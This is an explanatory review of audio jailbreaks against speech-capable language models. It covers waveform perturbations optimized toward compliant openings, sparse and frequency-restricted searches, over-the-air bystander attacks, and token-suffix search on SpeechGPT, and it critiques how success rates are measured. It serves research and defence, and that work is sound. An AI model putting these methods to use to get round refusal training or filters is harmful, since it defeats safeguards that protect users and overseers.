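# Audio jailbreaks at the waveform level and the discrete-token level, and what they show about safety controls

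## How speech reaches a language model, and where safeguards act

An audio language model takes speech or other sound as input and answers in text or speech. The voice mode of OpenAI's GPT-4o is a well-known example, and several research groups have published open models of the same kind. Developers train the underlying text models to refuse harmful requests and often put filters around them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway.

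Speech gives an attacker more options than text because sound reaches the model as numbers that the attacker can search directly. A signal-level attack optimizes a change to the waveform, the list of air-pressure samples that makes up a recording. A token-level attack searches over sequences of discrete speech tokens, the code numbers into which some models convert sound before the language model reads it. A spoken text jailbreak is much simpler. The attacker writes a jailbreak as text and has a speech synthesizer read it aloud, without optimizing the sound. Which of these attacks can work against a system depends first on how the system takes in speech.

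### One question, three designs

Suppose a user asks aloud, "What is the capital of France?", and the recording lasts two seconds. Speech models typically work with 16,000 samples a second, so the waveform is a list of 32,000 numbers.

In a cascade, a speech recognizer turns those numbers into a written sentence, a text model reads the sentence and writes "Paris", and a synthesizer speaks the answer. The *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) distinguishes cascades from end-to-end systems, in which the language model itself can take in and produce representations of speech. Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024), in *GLM-4-Voice*, list the drawbacks of cascades: delay, errors that compound from one stage to the next, and little ability to pick up or convey emotion. But passing only text to the language model has a safety advantage, because safeguards built for text apply unchanged and an attack on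 the sound can reach the model only by changing what the recognizer writes.

The field has been moving away from cascades. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual replacement as an acoustic encoder, a projector that maps the encoder's output into the language model's input space, and the language model.

Qwen2-Audio, from Alibaba, follows this pattern with continuous features, which are real-valued vectors that an encoder computes from short stretches of the waveform. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The system first converts the waveform into a mel-spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds, or 100 a second. An encoder that started out as Whisper large-v3, a speech recognizer from OpenAI, then processes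 the columns. Whisper's first layers halve the rate to 50 a second, a figure that *Voxtral* (2025) also gives for a newer model with the same encoder. In Qwen2-Audio, a pooling layer halves the rate again, so each resulting vector covers roughly 40 milliseconds and the question about France becomes about 50 vectors. The language model predicts each word of its answer from these vectors and the text so far, without a transcript at any stage.

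Qwen2-Audio answers in text and needs a separate synthesizer to produce speech, as *Continuous Speech Tokens Makes LLMs Robust Multi-Modality Learners* (2024) notes. Some researchers, as in that paper's title, also call continuous vectors "tokens", but below, a speech token is always a discrete code number. LLaMA-Omni can generate speech without a separate synthesizer. It joins a speech encoder, an adaptor, a language model and a speech decoder, and according to the abstract of *LLaMA-Omni* it needs no transcription. The decoder generates discrete units for the spoken reply from the language model's hidden states, as the survey *WavChat* (2024) explains. LLaMA-Omni represents incoming speech as continuous features, however, and only this side of the model matters for an attack on the input.

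SpeechGPT, a model from Fudan University, represents speech as discrete tokens. In *SpeechGPT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) pass the sound through HuBERT, a speech encoder trained on recordings without transcripts, and replace each vector it produces with that vector's cluster number. They then delete immediate repeats, so a long vowel may shrink to a single token. Finally, they add the cluster numbers to the vocabulary of a LLaMA text model and give each one its own embedding, so the model processes speech tokens the same way as text tokens.

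GLM-4-Voice, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, works on the same principle but uses a different speech tokenizer, the component that turns a waveform into discrete tokens. The same group describes the tokenizer in a companion paper, *Scaling Speech-Text Pre-training with Synthetic Interleaved Data* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024). They inserted a pooling layer and a quantization layer in the middle of Whisper large-v3's encoder, then trained the result further on speech recognition. This tokenizer turns the question about France into 25 tokens.

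### The nearest-codebook rule

Quantization replaces a feature vector by the nearest entry in a finite list, the codebook. The rule is

$$I(x)=\arg\min_{i\in\{1,\dots,V\}}\lVert x-c_i\rVert^2$$

Here x is the feature vector, a list of d real numbers. The codebook holds V vectors, c₁ to c_V, each also d numbers long. The squared expression in double bars is the squared distance between x and a codebook vector, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. "Arg min" returns the index i at which this distance is smallest, and that index, I(x), is the token. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule under the name q(x). SpeechGPT also assigns tokens this way, with its cluster centres as the codebook.

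A toy codebook with two entries, c₁ = (0, 0) and c₂ = (1, 0), illustrates the rule. The vector (0.4, 0.1) lies at squared distance 0.17 from c₁ and 0.37 from c₂, so it becomes token 1. The vector (0.3, 0.2) also becomes token 1, so the language model receives the same input for both. But (0.6, 0.1) becomes token 2. A small change to the sound therefore either leaves the token the same or replaces it with another, depending on whether the vector crosses a boundary. In a continuous model, the same change would reach the language model as a small shift in the vector.

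The rule complicates gradient-based optimization, whether the goal is to train a model or to attack one. Gradient methods rely on how the output changes when the input changes slightly, but a slight change in the input usually leaves the token the same. Guo and colleagues describe the standard remedy in training, the straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient across the quantization step as though the step were not there.

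Tokenizers also differ in how many codebooks they use. Residual quantization uses several in sequence, each encoding the error left by the previous ones. Mimi, the tokenizer of the speech model Moshi, uses eight codebooks at 12.5 frames per second, or 100 tokens per second of audio. GLM-4-Voice uses one codebook, so it has one token per frame.

GLM-4-Voice converts each second of speech into 12.5 tokens, one for every 0.08 seconds. The waveform has 16,000 samples in that second, or 1,280 per token. The codebook has 16,384 (2^14) entries, so each token carries at most 14 bits and the tokens for one second carry at most 175. At 16 bits a sample, a common recording format, one second of waveform takes 256,000 bits. An enormous number of different recordings must therefore share any token sequence that real speech produces.

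This compression preserves mainly the words. On clean English read speech, Zeng and colleagues measured a word error rate of 2.10% for the version that produces 12.5 tokens a second, against 2.50% for the original Whisper. The comparison favors the tokenizer because they had trained it further on recognition data. A version with 50 tokens a second did better, at 1.85%. Still, a plainly spoken request, harmful or not, will come through quantization more or less intact.

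Each token covers 0.08 seconds of audio, but the encoder processes sound in two-second blocks, and each token depends on its whole block and all earlier ones. An attacker who changes the audio at one moment can therefore alter tokens at other moments.

### What the attacker can reach

An attacker with white-box access can look inside the model. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of jailbreaks against twelve audio language models, classes a method as white-box if it needs the model's gradients, its output probabilities or the ability to fine-tune it. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read or hear the answers, which is enough for a spoken text jailbreak. Peng and colleagues made theirs by applying four known text methods to 246 harmful requests and converting the results to speech with Google's synthesizer. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language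 Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls the most direct form of spoken text jailbreak a "literal attack".

An attacker may also have partial knowledge of a model, usually called grey-box access, where they know one component but not the rest. Feng and colleagues list one such attack, on the encoder. Audio language models seem rather exposed to it because developers keep reusing the same encoder. Qwen2-Audio, Voxtral and the GLM-4-Voice tokenizer all derive from Whisper large-v3, whose weights are public. Further training changes each copy, so an attack developed on one may not work on another.

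Token-level attacks raise a question of access that text attacks don't. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine can insert token numbers directly into its input, but a customer of a voice service can only send sound, and the service's tokenizer determines the resulting tokens.

### How researchers count a success

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge rates the model's answer harmful. In Feng and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified,

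$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E(\tilde{x}_i,M(\tilde{x}_i))$$

where n is the number of requests, x̃ᵢ the i-th request after the attacker has altered it, M(x̃ᵢ) the model's answer, and E the judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.

The judge is usually another language model, which scores the answer against written criteria. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o score text answers from 1 (safest) to 5 (most unsafe) and counted 4 or more as a successful attack. Over three repeated runs, GPT-4o was inconsistent on 0.83% of answers. On 180 answers that people also rated, its ratings agreed almost perfectly with theirs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.97, where 1 is full agreement). The cut-off at 4 is a choice, and a lower one would raise every success rate.

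An older and cheaper method searches the answer for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counts everything else as a success. Peng and colleagues noticed that Gemini 2.0 and SALMONN, another audio language model, often reply with "Sure" or "Yes, I can help you" and then nothing of substance. Phrase matching counts such a reply as a jailbreak, though a judge should not. It also counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then supplies the harmful material. In an invented case of 100 answers, where 40 are clean refusals, 25 are empty or off-topic and 35 are harmful, phrase matching gives a success rate of 60% and a judge gives 35%. Because the mix varies by model and by attack, no fixed correction converts one figure into the other.

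Attack success rates scored by a judge also need careful interpretation, especially for speech. A model that mishears a request gives a harmless answer, which lowers its attack success rate without making it safer. Peng and colleagues suspect this happened with SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, another token-based model. Attacks on both models succeeded less often in speech than in text, but both also handled speech poorly in general.

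The number of tries also affects the reported success rate. For one persuasion-based method, Peng and colleagues prepared 40 versions of every request and counted a success if any of them worked. If each version had an independent 5% chance of working, the reported rate would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Results differ even for harmful requests read aloud with no jailbreak, which had an average success rate of 21.5% in JALMBench and 7.1% in Feng and colleagues' study, which used different models and requests. Attack success rates are therefore safest to compare within a single paper.

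A system that refused every request would get the best possible score, zero, so Feng and colleagues also report the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a system refuses.

### Where a safeguard can act

Between the microphone and the answer there are six places to put a safeguard, though not every design has all of them.

| Point | What a safeguard there has to work with | Where it exists |
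|---|---|---|
| Sound | The full waveform: words, voice, background noise and any optimized disturbance | Every design |
| Tokenizer | Feature vectors, the chosen tokens and the distance between each vector and its codebook entry | Discrete-token models |
| Internal activations | The hidden states that the model computes from the whole input | Every design, for whoever runs the model |
| System prompt | No input of its own: a fixed instruction that the model reads along with the request | Every design |
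| Transcript | The words as a recognizer wrote them, without the sound | Cascades, or wherever an operator adds a recognizer |
| Output | The answer, as text or as speech | Every design |

Feng and colleagues' survey gives examples for several of these. Some defenders add noise to the sound to disrupt an optimized disturbance, and others run a separate classifier on it to check for harmful speech. Some work on the activations instead, pushing the hidden states in a direction associated with refusal or switching off the neurons that react most to attacks. Refusal training has no single place in the table because it changes the model's weights, which affect everything the model processes.

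End-to-end designs give up the transcript, which a text filter could check. An operator can restore it by running a speech recognizer alongside the model, but the two process the sound separately and may arrive at different words. SpeechGPT is a partial exception. Zhang and colleagues trained it to generate text before its spoken reply, and a filter could check that text. But the text comes from the model under attack, so an input that has already steered the model may have steered the text too.

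Output filters have little time to act before playback starts. GLM-4-Voice alternates between 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens, and Zeng and colleagues start playing sound once the first 13 text tokens and 10 speech tokens (0.8 seconds of speech) exist. Waiting to filter the whole answer would lose the quick response that the design is meant to provide. To avoid delaying playback, a filter has to make its first decision on 13 text tokens. The same group's earlier chatbot can also go from speech to speech with no text in between. In that mode, a text filter would first need speech recognition to transcribe the model's output.

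## Signal-level attacks: changing the waveform

A signal-level attack starts with a recording and adds a second waveform to it, called the perturbation. The attacker shapes the perturbation so that a chosen kind of answer becomes more likely, and usually caps its size so that the recording still sounds much as it did before. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, state the problem in a form that much of this research shares. Slightly simplified, it is

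$$\min_{\delta}\;-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(r_i\mid x+\delta,\,t,\,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta_s|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every sample } s$$

Here x is the original recording, δ the perturbation and t any text given to the model with the sound. The words r₁ to r_m are the opening of the reply that the attacker wants, normally one that agrees to help. The model gives each of these words a probability p, which depends on the sound, the text and the words before it. ε is the most that any single sample of the waveform may change.

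In an invented example, the model at first gives the three words of an opening probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9, so the average of their negative logarithms is 1.80. If a perturbation raises the first probability to 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged, the average falls to 0.30. The first word accounts for most of the initial average because a model trained to refuse is more likely to begin with an apology. According to earlier work cited by Fang and colleagues, safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, which makes the opening an attractive target.

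Getting a model to begin its answer the way the attacker wants doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer will comply. Fang and colleagues tried three rules for when to stop optimizing. On Qwen3-Omni, a model from Alibaba, the loosest rule led to answers without a stock refusal for 92% of recordings, but the judge counted only 32% as compliance. With the strictest rule, the figures were 100% and 87%.

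Attackers can also target more than the opening of a response. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) altered audio to raise the probability that a model would produce any of 66 derogatory sentences. They left the text prompt empty so that the same audio might work with any typed request.

The size of the perturbation also varies a good deal. In Fang and colleagues' main sparse attack, the original speech had on average 116 to 176 times the power of the perturbation (20.65 to 22.45 decibels), depending on the model. They call this moderate, and a listener might well notice the perturbation. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to hide the harmful intent rather than the noise. In most of their settings, they dropped the cap on the perturbation's size and required only that the result be valid audio.

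### How the gradient reaches the sound

In a model with continuous features, the attacker can differentiate every step from the waveform to the probability of the next word. For each sample, the attacker can therefore compute how the loss, the quantity to minimize, would change if that sample moved slightly:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\delta_s}=\sum_j\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j}\cdot\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial\delta_s}$$

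L is the loss, and the z_j are the numbers in the encoder's feature vectors. The first factor measures how the loss responds to a feature, and the second measures how the feature responds to the sound. The attacker moves every sample a little in the direction that lowers the loss, trims whatever exceeds the cap, and repeats. For the two-second question about France, one pass through the model gives all 32,000 slopes.

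Text doesn't allow this because, as Gupta and colleagues note, a gradient step doesn't generally land on a valid text token. A speech codebook also blocks the gradient, because quantization has zero slope almost everywhere. Chen, Song and colleagues can therefore optimize directly only against continuous models, while the AdvWave attack works around the codebook in two stages.

### Noise, edits and spoken jailbreaks

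Gupta and colleagues tested random noise as an attack on SALMONN-7B, using requests that the model otherwise refused. Unoptimized noise, which uses no information about the model, succeeded 8% of the time. When they optimized a recording that began as random noise, success rose above 30%. When the recording began as silence, success never exceeded 10%, which suggests that the optimization needs some existing structure to work with.

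Simple audio edits, such as changing the speed or pitch, don't require gradients either. Gupta and colleagues describe Best-of-N Jailbreaking (Hughes and colleagues, 2024), an attack that applies such edits at random to a request until one version gets a harmful answer. The attacker needs only black-box access but may need many tries.

A spoken text jailbreak changes only the words, whereas a signal-level attack can change the sound and keep the words. The cleanest test of a signal-level attack therefore compares the same recording with and without the perturbation. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, ran this test on 520 harmful requests read aloud by a synthesizer. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 0.8% of the plain recordings and 76.7% of the perturbed ones. For LLaMA-Omni the figures were 41% and 61%, so most of the harmful answers there were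 not due to the perturbation.

All four studies give the attacker white-box access to the models on which they optimize, but they differ in most other respects.

| Study | Models | Original recording | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | SALMONN-7B | A song or short clips of speech, with the harmful request typed separately | Mixtral 8x7B |
| Fang and colleagues | Qwen3-Omni, Qwen2.5-Omni, LLaMA-Omni | The harmful request, read aloud | A Mistral model fine-tuned to recognize compliance; Gemini 3 Flash for LLaMA-Omni |
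| Chen, Kim and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2-Audio | The harmful request, read aloud | GPT-4o-mini; Llama 3 8B for several control tests |
| Chen, Song and colleagues | Eight continuous models, with several tests on Qwen-Audio only | A spoken instruction, harmless speech, sound effects or music | A HarmBench classifier, or a match with one fixed reply |

### Hidden speech, and attacks without it

Gupta and colleagues examined how the model might interpret their perturbations. SALMONN suits this because it has two encoders, Whisper for speech and BEATs for general audio, and both can produce readable output. At each round of optimization, they logged Whisper's transcript and BEATs's five most likely labels. They used five recordings, including a song with the words "Perfect Love" and a boy asking about the highest mountain in the world.

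With no cap on the perturbation, the transcript of the song turned into first-person declarations of bigotry within 100 rounds. People could make out little or nothing in the added noise, but BEATs began listing "speech" among its top labels. Many transcripts began with "I", and success tended to jump when the transcript became especially unpleasant. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the perturbation creates a toxic persona, which the language model then continues.

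The pattern has exceptions. The boy's question passed through phrases about hate, never became a first-person statement, and ended as nonsense about hay. By the last logged round, the song's transcript had become a harmless "I'm thinking about it". The language model receives features from the two encoders, not these transcripts, and a transcript is only one possible interpretation of those features.

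The stealthier perturbations are stronger evidence that an attack can work without hidden speech. Gupta and colleagues tried three ways to conceal the change: capping its size at every sample, keeping it out of the frequencies that people hear well, and putting a very short burst of sound before an untouched recording. The BEATs labels stayed the same, and Whisper still transcribed the original words correctly, so a text filter on the transcript would have had nothing to catch. The attacks still succeeded on 7% to 40% of requests by one account in the paper, and on up to 55% by another. The three methods averaged between 14% and 17.7%.

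Tighter limits did not consistently lower success rates, and two of the three methods succeeded most often under the strictest limit. Small samples may explain part of this. The main comparisons used 60 hate-related requests, and at that sample size a measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The definition of success was also fairly broad. The instructions to Mixtral covered rude or biased language, misinformation and political opinion as well as dangerous guidance, so many successes would be toxic text rather than usable instructions. But the attacked model still functioned under the perturbations, and its score generally stayed close to 100% on 20 reasoning questions that it could answer beforehand.

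### Which moments the search needs

Fang and colleagues asked whether an attacker has to change the whole recording at every step. Their "audio tokens" are continuous vectors, called frames, rather than codebook entries. The encoder's first layers produce these frames before attention mixes information from different moments, so each frame corresponds to a known stretch of the waveform. The recordings averaged 60 frames on Qwen3-Omni and 229 on the other two models.

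For each frame, the researchers summed the squared gradients at all its samples to measure how strongly the loss responds to changes in that frame. On Qwen3-Omni, about 16% of the frames accounted for 90% of the total over the whole search. The concentration was similar on the other two models.

The researchers then built an attack that updates only the stretches with the largest sums at each step. They tested it on 50 harmful requests, each read by two synthetic voices. The table gives the attack success rate according to the judge.

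| Model | No perturbation | All stretches updated | A quarter updated at each step | Finished perturbation cut to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 87% | 86% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1% | 65% | 53% | 6% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 49% | 71% | 72% | 51% |

When the attack ignored three quarters of the stretches of audio at each step, it succeeded on one fewer recording out of 100 against Qwen3-Omni and twelve fewer against Qwen2.5-Omni. On a second set of 200 requests, the success rate against Qwen3-Omni fell from 76.5% to 70%, so the one-point loss on the first set probably understates the drop. Success on the first set was still 67% when the attack used a tenth of the stretches, but fell to 38% with a twentieth.

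The search can evidently work with a small part of the gradient at a time, but it doesn't follow that a finished jailbreak is confined to a quarter of the recording. The attack reselects its quarter at every step, so changes can build up over much more of the recording than that. When Fang and colleagues instead optimized the whole recording and then erased all but the highest-ranked quarter of the perturbation, the attack lost almost all of its effect, as the last column of the table shows. The 51% success rate on LLaMA-Omni is about the same as for the unmodified recording.

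The LLaMA-Omni row also used a different judge. Fang and colleagues found that the fine-tuned Mistral judge classified LLaMA-Omni's empty agreement as compliance, so they used Gemini 3 Flash with stricter instructions for that row.

### Which frequencies matter

In an October 2026 audit, Chen, Kim and colleagues analyzed finished perturbations by frequency. The audit covers one attack, AdvWave-P, a variant of AdvWave that adds a capped perturbation to the whole recording. For each of the 520 requests, they split the perturbation into frequency bands, deleted one band, rebuilt the waveform and gave it to Qwen2-Audio again. The speech stayed intact, so any drop in success came from deleting that band.

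Deleting any one of eight bands cut the success rate from 76.7% to between 5% and 29%. The bands' ranking by importance closely matched their ranking by share of the perturbation's energy (rank correlation 0.95), which may explain why the highest band looked the most important. The researchers therefore redrew the eight bands so that each held the same average energy. Deleting any one of the new bands left a success rate of 7% to 16%, a much narrower range.

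In a finer division into 16 bands of equal energy, deleting a narrow band near the top of the range reduced success the most, to 10%. The researchers had no matched control at this resolution, so they leave open whether that band is special.

They also tested whether the shape of a deletion matters. In one control, they removed as much energy from as many time-frequency points as a band deletion would, but scattered the points. The attack survived this better than it survived losing a whole band, especially a low one. In another control, they turned the whole perturbation down to remove a band's worth of energy, and success stayed at 75% to 79%. But this changes the perturbation far less than deleting a band does, so it shows only that the attack tolerates a small change in loudness.

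As in Fang and colleagues' experiments, restricting the search for a perturbation reduced success much less than removing parts of a finished one. In a test on 50 requests, finished perturbations succeeded 80% of the time with all eight frequency bands, but only 28% with seven. When the researchers instead optimized new perturbations within random sets of frequencies covering about half the spectrum, the success rate averaged 86%, against 95% with no restriction. Much narrower searches were less successful, with rates of 0% and 25% for two single bands and 40% for the two combined. The search experiments were a pilot on 20 requests for which the attack had already worked, so their exact rates deserve little weight.

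Most likely, the parts of a finished perturbation depend on each other, but many different perturbations would work. If so, the damage from deleting a frequency band is weak evidence of how well a filter would protect a model, because an attacker who knew which frequencies an operator removed could search for a perturbation in the others. Chen, Kim and colleagues also point out that they deleted parts of the perturbation alone, whereas a real filter would have to act on the mixture of speech and perturbation and might remove useful speech.

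### Inside the language model

For each deleted band, the audit also measured how far the hidden states at the audio positions moved in each of the 32 layers of Qwen2-Audio's language model. After adjustment for the request and the band's energy, larger movements were associated with more attack failures at every layer. The coefficient for this association grew from 0.63 where audio enters the language model to 0.93 at layer 30, a difference of 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.51).

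This correlation doesn't show where the jailbreak takes effect. The unadjusted curve also rose with depth, but its rise was not clearly different from that of random curves of similar smoothness (p = 0.18).

In 12 cases, the researchers also copied hidden states from a successful attack into a run with a deleted band, one layer at a time. This restored the attack in 83% of cases at the entrance to the language model, but in none from layer 18 to layer 30. By those later layers, the positions after the audio had already used information from the damaged version, so the failure there is compatible with an effect that builds up over many layers.

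The headline rate of 76.7% is uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 120 answers to attacked recordings without knowing which condition they came from. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, had missed 13 of the 99 answers the researcher considered harmful and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 21. Correcting for these errors raises the rate to about 87%. But on a set of 50 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol, a stricter judge, found a rate of 64%, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 76%. The two judges largely agreed on which deletions hurt most, so the comparison between bands seems more reliable than the absolute rate.

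### What a perturbation can survive

A perturbation may stop working even when the audio is unchanged. Chen, Kim and colleagues made two further sets, one with a smaller cap and one with a larger cap, and tested each on 50 requests. The smaller-cap set succeeded on 84% of requests during optimization but only 32% when the researchers ran it again from a fresh start. The larger-cap set fell from 76% to 40%. They haven't identified the cause, but success measured during optimization can evidently overstate what an attacker would get later.

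Chen, Song and colleagues tested harder conditions in two settings. In the first, the attacker is the user, and the HarmBench classifier labels the answer as harmful or not. In the second, the attacker plays a sound just after someone else has spoken to a voice assistant. This attack succeeds if the reply opens with a fixed, rude refusal, which would annoy the user but gives nobody dangerous information. That target is also easier to reach, and the researchers report nearly 100% success when they know the user's words in advance.

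A bystander usually wouldn't know the user's prompts, so Chen, Song and colleagues optimized each sound against several example prompts at once and tested it on others. On Qwen-Audio, the success rate on these unseen prompts was at least 73%, whether the attacker was the user or a bystander. (The paper's introduction gives higher minimums, 87% for the user and 76% for the bystander.) Bystander sounds optimized against a single prompt almost never worked on another.

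Gupta and colleagues found similar but weaker generality on SALMONN. They optimized a one-second burst of noise in front of four of their five recordings, then tested it in front of the fifth. The success rate averaged 28.3% across the five choices of held-out recording. A burst optimized on all five recordings reached 40% when played alone.

Timing was a minor obstacle. A bystander can't predict when the user will stop talking, so Chen, Song and colleagues placed their sound after the user's speech and varied the gap during optimization. The attack's success rate on Qwen-Audio stayed near 100% with gaps of up to 100 milliseconds. Their equipment took 25 milliseconds on average to detect the end of speech and trigger a loudspeaker. The experiment didn't test sounds that overlap with the user's voice.

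Playing the sounds through the air weakened the attacks more because a room adds echoes. In the bystander setting, sounds optimized without echoes failed completely on Qwen-Audio. Chen, Song and colleagues then included simulated echoes in the optimization and repeated the test in a room with an air conditioner running and traffic outside. The attack worked at least once in ten tries for every prompt when it and the user's voice came from opposite sides of the microphone, and for 70% of prompts when both came from the same side. When the attacker was the user and the loudspeaker was two metres from the microphone, 88% of requests got a harmful answer at least once in ten tries.

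Counting an attack as successful if any of ten tries works overstates how often it would succeed with only one chance. For the bystander setting, Chen, Song and colleagues also report the share of individual tries that worked on eight continuous models. The ranges run from the least to the most vulnerable model.

| Distance | Individual tries that worked | Prompts with at least one success in ten |
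|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 66–84% | 94–100% |
| 2 metres | 40–68% | 40–92% |
| 3 metres | 22–44% | 30–70% |

Gupta and colleagues did not account for echoes when they optimized their attacks. They played nine of the attacks through a speaker in a quiet room, recorded them with a phone and gave the recordings to SALMONN. The average success rate fell from 30% to 12.8%, a larger drop than from denoising, filtering out high and low frequencies, or adding brief silences.

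## Token-level attacks: searching the model's speech codebook

A codebook blocks the gradient between the waveform and the model's answer, so an attacker can't simply adjust the sound step by step. One way around this is to set the waveform aside and search over the token numbers themselves. In a token-level attack, the attacker looks for a sequence of discrete speech tokens that makes a chosen reply likely, and converts it into sound afterwards. A common form keeps the tokens of a spoken request and adds more at the end:

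$$\min_{s\in\{1,\dots,V\}^n}\;-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(r_i\mid u,\,s,\,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

Here u is the token sequence of the request, s is the n tokens the attacker may choose, and V is the number of codebook entries. The symbols r and p mean the same as in the formula for signal-level attacks.

The attacker no longer has to keep a change small, but each token must be one of the codebook's V discrete entries. GLM-4-Voice's codebook has 16,384 entries, so ten tokens, which last 0.8 seconds, can form about 10⁴² sequences. That is too many to try, so the attacker has to improve one sequence gradually.

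### Suffixes in text and in speech

Attackers of text models had the same problem earlier. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) added a string of text tokens, called an "adversarial suffix", to the end of a harmful request and optimized it to make the model answer. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), still uses gradients. GCG computes a gradient at each position of the suffix to find promising replacement tokens, then keeps the candidate with the lowest loss (*SlotGCG*, 2026).

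SpeechGPT puts speech tokens and text tokens in one vocabulary, so the two searches are mathematically similar. The attacks differ mainly in how easily a person or a filter can spot them. A text suffix is often gibberish, but its characters are readable, and Chen, Song and colleagues note that a simple check for improbable text may catch it. Speech tokens are only code numbers, so a harmful sequence looks much like a harmless one until someone converts it to sound.

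Reading a text suffix aloud doesn't make it work as a speech suffix. Chen, Song and colleagues tried this with GCG suffixes and found that they depend on punctuation and invented words, which a synthesizer may not pronounce or a recognizer may not pass on. A search over speech tokens avoids converting text to speech because it works in the model's own vocabulary for sound.

### The attack on SpeechGPT

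*Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper on SpeechGPT, is the main published example of a token-level attack. The attack converts a spoken harmful question into tokens and appends random ones. It then repeatedly tries replacements for the appended tokens, keeping those that make the model more likely to give a chosen reply. Once the model complies, the whole sequence is converted back into sound.

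Ma and colleagues call their attack "white-box", but they assume less access than the term suggests. Their attacker has SpeechGPT's tokenizer and its vocoder (the component that turns tokens into sound), knows the template that surrounds a user's input, and sees the loss for the chosen reply. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters or gradients, so, unlike GCG, the search cannot use gradients to choose replacement tokens.

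Under JALMBench's definition, this attack is white-box because its loss is computed from the model's output probabilities, and access to those is enough. Chen, Song and colleagues reserve the term for attacks that require complete knowledge of the model, including its parameters, so by their definition this attack is grey-box.

It's unclear who would have exactly this access. A voice service normally returns an answer without the probabilities of other answers, so its customers can't compute the loss. Someone who runs SpeechGPT on their own machine can compute gradients as well as the loss. Ma and colleagues describe an attacker who queries the model with audio, but their search evaluates token sequences directly. An attacker limited to audio would have to convert every candidate into sound before testing it.

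### Success on sixty questions

The test covered six categories: illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud, pornography and privacy violation. Ma and colleagues picked ten questions per category at random from an existing set and judged the answers mostly by hand. They don't report the judging criteria or the number of raters.

Ma and colleagues compared the attack with four other inputs. Two came from *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* by Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024), which used spoken role-play prompts with a setting, a character and a plot. The third was the harmful question read aloud with nothing added. For the fourth, Ma and colleagues left out the harmful speech and optimized every token. They call this input "random noise", which is misleading because the search determines the tokens.

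| Input to SpeechGPT | Average success rate | Lowest and highest category |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful speech plus optimized tokens (the attack) | 0.89 | 0.80–0.95 |
| Optimized tokens only, without the harmful speech | 0.83 | 0.70–0.90 |
| Spoken role-play | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 |
| Spoken role-play, "Plot" version | 0.30 | 0–0.70 |
| Plain harmful speech | 0.23 | 0–0.40 |

The paper's text gives 0.30 for plain harmful speech, but the six category rates average 0.23. The 0.30 probably comes from the "Plot" row.

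With 60 questions, the headline rate has a 95% margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.89\times 0.11}{60}}\approx 0.08$$

so the data are compatible with anything from roughly 0.81 to 0.97. The rate for optimized tokens alone is 50 questions out of 60, and the rate for the full attack is equivalent to 53.5. If the two sets of results were independent, the difference of 0.06 would have a margin of about 0.12. Both inputs used the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could be more precise, but Ma and colleagues report only category totals. Their conclusion that the spoken content makes the attack stronger therefore has little support.

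The lead over the more successful role-play prompts is also uncertain, at 0.14 with a margin of error of nearly the same size. The comparison also favors the token search, because the search received feedback from SpeechGPT over hundreds of rounds, while the role-play prompts came from work on a different model, GPT-4o. The attack's leads over the "Plot" version (0.89 against 0.30) and plain harmful speech (0.89 against 0.23) are far too large to be due to chance.

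The 0.95 for illegal activity is also puzzling, because if each of ten questions is either a success or a failure, the rate has to be a multiple of 0.1. Some categories in a test with three synthetic voices also have rates of 0.95 or 0.85. Perhaps each question was run twice, so that 0.95 means 19 successes in 20, or perhaps some answers got half a point. Ma and colleagues mention "repeated inference" but not the number of runs. Repeated runs would not shrink the margin of error by much, since two runs of one question tend to have the same outcome.

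The averages in the voice test were 0.91, 0.88 and 0.88. The highest and lowest differ by one and a half questions, so the test gives no evidence that the choice among these voices matters.

### Did the answers address the questions?

The 0.83 for optimized tokens alone is the most puzzling result in the study. The model apparently answered the spoken question about as often when it was missing from the input as when it was included.

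The question probably came from the target response. Ma and colleagues searched for tokens that would make the model begin by agreeing, and they attribute some failures to "overly long and specific target responses". If the target names the topic, as in "Sure, here is how to" followed by the forbidden act, a successful search makes the model state the topic itself. The model can then continue from that opening without having understood any question in the audio.

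If so, a success shows that the attacker can steer SpeechGPT into a harmful opening and that the model will continue from there. This is still a failure of its safeguards, but it differs from getting the model to answer a harmful question in its speech input. To tell the two apart, researchers could show raters only the answers and ask them to pick the matching question, then repeat the test with targets that don't name the topic.

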